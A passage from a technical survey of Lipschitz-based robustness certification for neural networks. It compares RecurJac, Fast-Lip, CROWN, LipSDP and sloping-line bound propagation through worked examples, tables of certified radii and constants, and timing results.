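where $L(t)$ is the Lipschitz constant for the ball of radius $t$.

In the toy example at $x = 2$, both neurons stay on within distance 1, so $L(t) = 1$ there. Beyond that distance the second neuron can switch off, and $L(t) = 3$. Using the single constant 3 for the whole ball gives a certified radius of $4/3$, since the margin is 4. The integral of $L(t)$ grows by 1 over the first unit of distance and by 3 over the second, so it reaches the margin at a radius of 2. This is the true distance and matches the direct route.

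Zhang and colleagues use 30 equal slices, so the algorithm overestimates the integral by at most $\tfrac{R}{30}\,[L(R) - L(0)]$ if $L(t)$ grows with $t$. Each candidate $R$ in the search requires pre-activation bounds and a RecurJac run for each of 30 balls, whereas using CROWN directly requires only one pass for one ball.

### Certified radii

The CROWN paper allows a clean comparison between the direct route and Fast-Lip. Zhang and colleagues reused Weng and colleagues' trained networks and their 100 test images. The images come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For each image, they certified the margin over one rival class at a time: the runner-up, a randomly chosen class or the least likely class. These are the average $\ell_\infty$ radii for random rival classes:

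| Network | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, 1,024 neurons each | 0.02512 | 0.03083 | 0.03353 |
| MNIST, 3 layers, 1,024 neurons each | 0.01236 | 0.02216 | 0.02576 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 1,024 neurons each | 0.00264 | 0.00823 | 0.00997 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, 2,048 neurons each | 0.00030 | 0.00170 | 0.00212 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, 2,048 neurons each | 0.00007 | 0.00090 | 0.00114 |
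| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 1,024 neurons each | 0.00008 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 |

CROWN certifies a radius 1.3 times Fast-Lip's on networks with two layers and about 21 times Fast-Lip's on those with seven. The networks were not all trained on the same dataset, but the ratio rises from 1.3 to 3.8 across the three trained on digits. CROWN's advantage over Fast-Lin is much smaller, at most 28 percent across all the networks, norms and rival classes tested. On the larger networks, CROWN takes roughly twice as long as Fast-Lin.

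All these methods can certify distances well below the true one. Weng and colleagues used Reluplex, a much slower exact solver, to compute the true $\ell_\infty$ distances on digit networks small enough for it, with only 20 neurons per layer. For random rival classes, the true distance averaged 0.078 on the two-layer network, compared with 0.031 from Fast-Lin and 0.027 from Fast-Lip. On the three-layer network, the averages were 0.068, 0.023 and 0.014, respectively.

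Bounding derivatives can certify a larger radius than bounding the output. Fast-Lip does so in one setting, the two-layer network with $\ell_1$ distance, where its average radius for random rival classes is 5.10, against 4.18 for CROWN. On the two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, its radius of 4.86 also exceeds the 4.68 from a linear program that makes the best use of straight-line enclosures. A likely reason is that the Lipschitz constant for $\ell_1$ distance is the largest single derivative, so Fast-Lip avoids the looseness that comes from adding up extremes that occur at different inputs.

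For RecurJac, Zhang and colleagues reported certified $\ell_\infty$ radii on MNIST networks with three and four layers and 1,024 neurons per layer. They trained one version of each network in the ordinary way and another on adversarial examples with perturbations of up to 0.3. The radii are averages over 100 images, here again for random rival classes:

| Network | Training | Fast-Lip | RecurJac | Increase |
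|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | Ordinary | 0.0237 | 0.0287 | 21% |
| 3 layers | Adversarial | 0.1175 | 0.1375 | 17% |
| 4 layers | Ordinary | 0.0188 | 0.0240 | 27% |
| 4 layers | Adversarial | 0.0527 | 0.0860 | 63% |

The largest gain was for the runner-up class on the adversarially trained four-layer network, where the radius rose 74 percent, from 0.0423 to 0.0735. RecurJac clearly improves on Fast-Lip here, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the recursion. CROWN's pre-activation bounds and the integral certificate could each have contributed, and the paper doesn't measure their effects separately. Even the larger radii are far below 0.3. The adversarially trained networks may be robust beyond the radii RecurJac can prove, or stronger attacks may succeed at those distances.

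The table in the RecurJac paper has no column for CROWN or Fast-Lin, so it doesn't show whether the recursion closes the gap to these direct methods. Weng and colleagues' paper provides a partial answer, with Fast-Lin radii for adversarially trained MNIST networks that have the same layer sizes and training perturbation, tested on the same types of rival class. For random rival classes, the radii are 0.1728 with three layers and 0.1121 with four, 26 and 30 percent larger than RecurJac's. The gap is similar for the other types of rival class.

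This comparison depends on how closely the two papers' networks match. Their Fast-Lip radii for the adversarially trained networks differ by less than 7 percent, which suggests that the networks are the same or very similar, but neither paper confirms it. For the ordinary four-layer network, the Fast-Lip radii differ more than tenfold, so comparing those results would mean little. On this evidence, the direct route was probably still the better way to certify a radius, even with Fast-Lin's simpler lines. But RecurJac also bounds the derivatives themselves, which can prove, for instance, that a score always rises with a particular input.

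### RecurJac as linear bound propagation

The two routes are more closely related than they first seemed. CROWN uses linear bound propagation, which passes straight-line bounds from layer to layer and so preserves how each quantity depends on earlier ones. Shi and colleagues observed that the chain rule is also a layered computation, so the same technique can bound its result. They wrote the Jacobian calculation as a second network attached to the original. The original network supplies the pre-activation bounds, and the attached one multiplies weights by activation derivatives from the output back to the input.

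In the attached network, the nonlinear step is the product $G\,s$, where $G$ is the derivative with respect to a neuron's output and $s$ is the neuron's own derivative. If the neuron is stable, $s$ is a constant and the product is linear in $G$. If the neuron is unstable and $G$ cannot be negative, the product lies between 0 and $G$. Both bounds are linear in $G$, and RecurJac uses the same bounds.

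The methods differ when the sign of $G$ is unknown. RecurJac then uses an interval bound, which amounts to enclosing the product between two horizontal lines. Suppose $G$ lies between $-p$ and $q$, with $p$ and $q$ positive, and the neuron is unstable. RecurJac uses $-p \le G\,s \le q$. Shi and colleagues noticed that the exact upper limit, as a function of $G$, is $\max\{G, 0\}$, which is a ReLU. The exact lower limit is $\min\{G, 0\}$, a ReLU flipped both ways. Joining the ends of each graph gives

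$$\frac{p}{p+q}\,(G - q) \;\le\; G\,s \;\le\; \frac{q}{p+q}\,(G + p).$$

These sloping lines enclose exactly half the area between RecurJac's horizontal ones. The upper line lies above a graph that bends upwards and the lower line lies below one that bends downwards, so the best choice for each is the line joining the ends of its graph. Shi and colleagues proved that any other valid line is looser at every point between the ends. By contrast, CROWN has to choose its lower line adaptively because that line lies below a graph that bends upwards, where several slopes are reasonable. Shi and colleagues also showed that replacing their sloping lines with horizontal ones whenever the sign of $G$ is unknown gives RecurJac.

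A variation on the first worked network shows what the horizontal lines lose. Take

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 6) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 6.5),$$

with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x+3)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x+3)$ as before and $x$ between $-1$ and 1. Both first-layer neurons are always on, so $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$. The slope is 1 between 0 and 0.5 and 0 elsewhere.

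Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the derivatives of the two unstable neurons in the second layer. The derivatives of $f$ with respect to $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both $s_1 - s_2$, which has the interval $[-1, 1]$. Since its sign can change, RecurJac does not expand either derivative by the chain rule. It multiplies the intervals by the slopes of $h_1$ and $h_2$ and adds the results:

$$2 \cdot [-1, 1] - 1 \cdot [-1, 1] = [-3, 3].$$

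Keeping the linear dependence gives $2(s_1 - s_2) - (s_1 - s_2) = s_1 - s_2$, which lies in $[-1, 1]$. The bound on the Lipschitz constant falls from 3 to 1, the true value. The range still includes a slope of $-1$ because the method treats $s_1$ and $s_2$ as independent, although the second neuron can only be on when the first one is.

Running RecurJac or Fast-Lip forwards would also give $[-1, 1]$ here, because the slopes 2 and $-1$ combine into 1 before the calculation reaches the unstable neurons. Networks with unstable neurons nearer the input can cause the same kind of loss in the forward direction.

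In this example the first-layer neurons are stable, so the product is already linear, and the gain comes from keeping it linear instead of replacing it with an interval. Widening the input range to $[-2, 2]$ makes the first neuron unstable, so the sloping lines are needed to bound its product. Since $G = s_1 - s_2$ lies between $-1$ and 1, that product lies between $\tfrac{1}{2}(G - 1)$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(G + 1)$. Doubling it and subtracting $G$ for the other neuron cancels $G$ and gives $[-1, 1]$ again, while RecurJac still gives $[-3, 3]$.

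Shi and colleagues made a similar change to the last step, which adds up absolute derivatives to get the $\ell_\infty$ Lipschitz constant. For a derivative $J$ between $-1$ and 3, RecurJac uses the constant bound $|J| \le 3$. Shi and colleagues instead use the line joining the ends of the absolute-value graph, $|J| \le 1.5 + 0.5J$, which is tighter everywhere except at $J = 3$, where the two bounds are equal. Because this bound still contains $J$, terms that several derivatives share can cancel in the sum, even when the signs of those derivatives are unknown.

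## How tight the bounds are and how well they scale

Zhang and colleagues compared RecurJac's Lipschitz constants with those from Fast-Lip and the norm product on four networks. Three classify MNIST digits: a ten-layer leaky-ReLU network with 20 neurons per layer, a five-layer tanh network with 50 per layer, and a seven-layer ReLU network whose hidden layers narrow from 1,024 neurons to 32. The fourth is a ten-layer ReLU network for CIFAR-10 with hidden layers of up to 2,048 neurons. They bounded the constant over $\ell_\infty$ balls with radii from 0.001 to 1 around one randomly chosen image from each dataset.

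On the leaky-ReLU network, RecurJac's constants were up to about a hundred times smaller than Fast-Lip's, with the greatest advantage for small balls. For large balls, RecurJac's constants levelled off far below the norm product. These tests used very few images and included no exact values, so they show that RecurJac improves on Fast-Lip but not how close it comes to the true constant.

### The effect of the radius

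RecurJac gives these constants for one digit image on the seven-layer ReLU network:

| Radius of the ball | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 172 |
| 0.0043 | 209 |
| 0.0089 | 319 |
| 0.0127 | 486 |
| 0.0183 | 2,157 |
| 0.0264 | 368,216 |
| 0.0546 | 1,293,761 |
| 0.2336 | 2,024,336 |
| 1 | 2,027,718 |

At radius 0 the ball contains only the image itself, so the constant is the size of the gradient at that image. As the radius increases, the constant grows slowly, then jumps 170-fold between radii 0.018 and 0.026.

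The likely cause is that each unstable neuron widens the pre-activation bounds in the next layer, which makes more neurons there unstable. RecurJac then has to use interval bounds for most derivatives, and their looseness multiplies from layer to layer. The true Lipschitz constant may also grow with the ball's radius, but probably not nearly as fast.

Once every neuron that can switch is unstable, enlarging the ball no longer changes the bound. Its final value of 2.03 million is therefore a global Lipschitz constant. The norm product for this network is 19.4 million, almost ten times larger.

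The jump limits what RecurJac can certify. If these constants applied to a margin of 10, the ratio $10/486$ at radius 0.0127 would be about 0.021, so the whole ball would be safe. At radius 0.0183 the ratio would be 0.0046, so the larger ball would give a smaller certificate. The integral certificate avoids this loss, but it cannot get far past the jump because beyond radius 0.0264, a further 0.00003 would use up the entire margin.

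### Comparison with exact values

Jordan and Dimakis used their exact solver, LipMIP, to measure the error of several faster methods, including Fast-Lip but not RecurJac. On their digit network, with balls of radius 0.1, Fast-Lip's constants were 63 percent too high on average. On networks for an artificial dataset, over the whole unit hypercube, they were 388 percent too high.

LipSDP, another method in their comparison, gave a looser bound than Fast-Lip on the digits (114 percent too high) but a much tighter one on the hypercube (39 percent too high). It uses semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation over matrices, to find the smallest Lipschitz bound that follows from the fact that an activation function's slope between any two inputs lies in a fixed range. The bound holds for the whole input space, so it doesn't get looser as the region grows.

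Shi and colleagues included RecurJac in a similar comparison when presenting its successor. Two of them, Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh, also co-wrote RecurJac. The team trained small networks on artificial data with 16 inputs and 10 classes, and bounded the $\ell_\infty$ constant around one data point. They stopped LipMIP after 1,000 seconds if it had not finished. LipSDP works with Euclidean distance, so they multiplied its results by $\sqrt{16} = 4$ to make them valid for $\ell_\infty$ distance, which puts LipSDP at a disadvantage.

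In the table, "sloping lines" is their own method, which keeps a linear dependence where RecurJac uses an interval:

| Network | Radius | Exact | Norm product | LipSDP | RecurJac | Sloping lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 32 neurons each | 0.1 | 15.42 | 29.25 | 25.88 | 15.45 | 16.00 |
| 3 layers, 32 neurons each | 0.1 | 12.13 | 24.31 | 21.49 | 12.38 | 12.28 |
| 4 layers, 32 neurons each | 0.1 | 12.32 | 36.99 | 24.57 | 13.95 | 13.24 |
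| 8 layers, 32 neurons each | 0.1 | not solved | 180.87 | 49.00 | 195.16 | 35.64 |
| 3 layers, 64 neurons each | 0.01 | 15.49 | 33.02 | 27.27 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 3 layers, 64 neurons each | 0.05 | 15.71 | 33.02 | 27.27 | 16.17 | 16.00 |
| 3 layers, 64 neurons each | 0.1 | not solved | 33.02 | 27.27 | 20.25 | 17.45 |
| 3 layers, 64 neurons each | 0.2 | not solved | 33.02 | 27.27 | 65.28 | 40.34 |

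On small, shallow networks RecurJac is nearly exact. Its constant is 2 percent too high with three layers of 32 neurons and 13 percent too high with four. With two layers it gives a tighter bound than the sloping lines. This is odd, because the sloping lines cannot give a looser bound than RecurJac if both start from the same pre-activation bounds. The two programs probably computed those pre-activation bounds differently.

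RecurJac's bounds are loose when the network is deep or the ball is large. With eight layers, its Lipschitz bound is more than five times the one from sloping lines and is also larger than the norm product. At radius 0.2, its bound is about twice the norm product, and the bound from sloping lines is also larger than the norm product.

RecurJac's bound can never exceed the product of the layers' $\ell_\infty$ norms, since even plain interval arithmetic stays within that limit. The norm products in the table that are smaller than RecurJac's bounds therefore probably use a different norm. Jordan and Dimakis multiplied Euclidean norms and scaled the result by the square root of the number of inputs, and the same calculation would explain these figures.

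Shi and colleagues also tightened their bounds by *branch and bound*. The algorithm picks an unstable neuron and bounds the constant twice, once with the neuron on and once with it off. The larger of the two results is valid for the whole ball. The algorithm then splits the case with the loosest bound, and repeats this until time runs out. With a limit of 60 seconds, this lowered the bound for the eight-layer network from 35.64 to 30.32. LipMIP can also return a valid bound when stopped early, but after 1,000 seconds on the same network its bound was still 18,938.

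### Image classifiers

The same team then bounded the constants of larger networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection), averaging over 100 test images per dataset. Most of these networks are convolutional, meaning some layers slide a small set of weights across the image.

| Network | Norm product | RecurJac | Sloping lines |
|---|---|---|---|
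| MNIST, 3 layers, no convolutions | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 |
| TinyImageNet, 2 convolutional layers | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 |
| TinyImageNet, 4 convolutional layers | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 |

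RecurJac's original program could handle only the MNIST networks. For the other two datasets, Shi and colleagues reproduced its interval bounds in their own software. Their method becomes RecurJac when it uses those bounds, so the reproduction is a reasonable substitute for the original program when judging tightness.

No exact values are known for these networks, but the true constant cannot exceed any valid bound, so the table gives a minimum for RecurJac's error. On the last network, RecurJac's average is at least 28 times too high. On the smallest network, branch and bound lowered the average from 688 to 397, so RecurJac's 1,091 is at least 2.7 times too high. On the convolutional MNIST network, a minute of splitting lowered the average only from 5,473 to 5,459. Retraining both MNIST networks from five random starting points left RecurJac's disadvantage about the same.

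Even the tighter constants are too large for a useful certificate on the colour images. Dividing a margin of 10 by 18,638 gives a radius of about 0.0005, which is less than the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file (about 0.004 if pixel values run from 0 to 1).

### Running time

On the ten-layer CIFAR-10 network from 2019, the backward version of RecurJac took 10.5 seconds to compute each Lipschitz constant on one processor core. The forward version took an hour, and the variant that starts after the first layer took five hours. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why that variant was slower.

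The paper also gives a time of 2.4 seconds for "FastLin". Fast-Lin doesn't compute Lipschitz constants, so this is probably the time for Fast-Lip. If so, RecurJac's 10.5 seconds is 4.4 times as long, well within the factor of ten that the paper's analysis allows for ten layers. Computing a robustness certificate takes longer than computing a single Lipschitz constant. At 10.5 seconds per run, 30 slices take over five minutes for each candidate radius.

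Convolutions are a bigger obstacle because RecurJac's program needs an ordinary weight matrix for each layer, with an entry for every input-output pair, even though most entries are 0. In the smaller CIFAR-10 network of Shi and colleagues, the second convolutional layer has only 9,216 weights, but it turns 28,800 values into 25,088, so the full matrix has about 723 million entries. RecurJac has to multiply matrices of this size.

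RecurJac can be slow even on MNIST. It took 0.22 seconds per image on the network without convolutions, where the sloping-line method took 5 seconds, but 115 seconds on the convolutional network, where the sloping-line method took 8. Much of the difference on the convolutional network comes from the software rather than the bounds, because the sloping-line method's newer program processes convolutions directly and runs on a graphics processor. The timings on artificial data are less informative, since RecurJac took about 17 seconds on three-layer networks whatever their width, which suggests that most of this was a fixed start-up time.

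The newer program took between 11 and 137 seconds per image on the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks. Shi and colleagues say scaling it to networks such as ResNet, which has tens of convolutional layers, on the full ImageNet dataset is still difficult.

### Uses that need only the signs

A loose bound on a derivative can still prove its sign. If the interval for the derivative with respect to an input is $[0.1, 50]$, the upper end is too loose to give a useful Lipschitz constant, but the lower end proves that the output always rises with that input.

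Zhang and colleagues used RecurJac to search for regions without stationary points, inputs where every partial derivative is zero. A region has none if at least one derivative keeps the same sign throughout it. They trained leaky-ReLU networks with 2 to 10 layers and 20 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST, all with over 96 percent accuracy. For 500 images of the digit 1, they found the largest ball in which they could prove with RecurJac that at least one derivative of the score for "1" keeps its sign.

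For the two-layer network, the ball covers the entire input space. The slope of the leaky ReLU here is always between 0.3 and 1, so each neuron's contribution to a derivative keeps its sign and at least 30 percent of its largest size. If the positive contributions to one pixel's derivative total 10 at their largest and the negative ones total 2 in magnitude at their largest, the derivative is never below $0.3 \times 10 - 2 = 1$.

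The average radius falls steadily as the networks get deeper. With five layers, it is about 0.21 in Euclidean distance, measured on 100 images. Zhang and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the closest adversarial example becomes harder to find in deeper networks. But RecurJac's bounds also loosen with depth, so some of the decline may come from the method, which can fail to rule out a stationary point even where none exists.

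The other use is checking whether a network's output always rises or always falls with a given input. Shi and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 512 neurons per hidden layer on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they varied one feature across its full range in the dataset and kept the others fixed. These are the shares of people for whom each method proved that the score for high income always rises:

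| Feature | RecurJac | Sloping lines |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Years of education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved for any feature that the score always falls as the feature increases. The gap between the two methods is at most 8 percentage points, so RecurJac is much more competitive here than in bounding Lipschitz constants. In the remaining cases, the score may rise in some places and fall in others, or the bounds may be too loose to prove that it only rises or only falls.

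### More recent work

The sloping-line method is designed for $\ell_\infty$ distance, and its bounds may be much looser for Euclidean distance. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, address the Euclidean case by making LipSDP faster and local. LipSDP solves one large problem covering all layers, and the computation required grows steeply with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani split this problem into a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so the computation grows only linearly with depth.

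Xu and Sivaranjani's method also narrows the range of slopes for each neuron as it goes. It bounds how fast the neuron's pre-activation can change and multiplies this by the radius of the ball. If a pre-activation is 3 at the centre and changes at a rate of at most 20, it stays between 1 and 5 in a ball of radius 0.1, so a ReLU there is always on, with slope 1. They prove that narrower slope ranges never loosen the optimal bound from the full semidefinite problem. For very small balls, their constants approach the norm of the Jacobian at the centre.

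They report tighter bounds than global methods and speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional semidefinite programs. They cite RecurJac as earlier work on bounding Jacobians. Their constants are for Euclidean distance, so they are not directly comparable with the $\ell_\infty$ constants above.

Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, change the network instead of the bounding method. They replace some unstable ReLUs with linear functions, whose derivatives are constant, and then fine-tune the network with adversarial training. They choose neurons with wide pre-activation intervals and large weights into the next layer. They report that this lowers the $\ell_\infty$ constant to a level comparable to that of networks trained specifically for certification. They too cite RecurJac as related work, and a network with fewer unstable neurons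 should also be easier for RecurJac to bound.

Han and Kim also state a lemma that replacing unstable ReLUs with linear functions of slope at most 1 never raises the local Lipschitz constant. This is false as a general claim about the true constant. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ and has constant 1, but replacing the second ReLU with its input, $-x$, gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + x$, which has slope 2 for positive $x$. The evidence for their method is therefore experimental, and the choice of neurons and the fine-tuning both affect the results.
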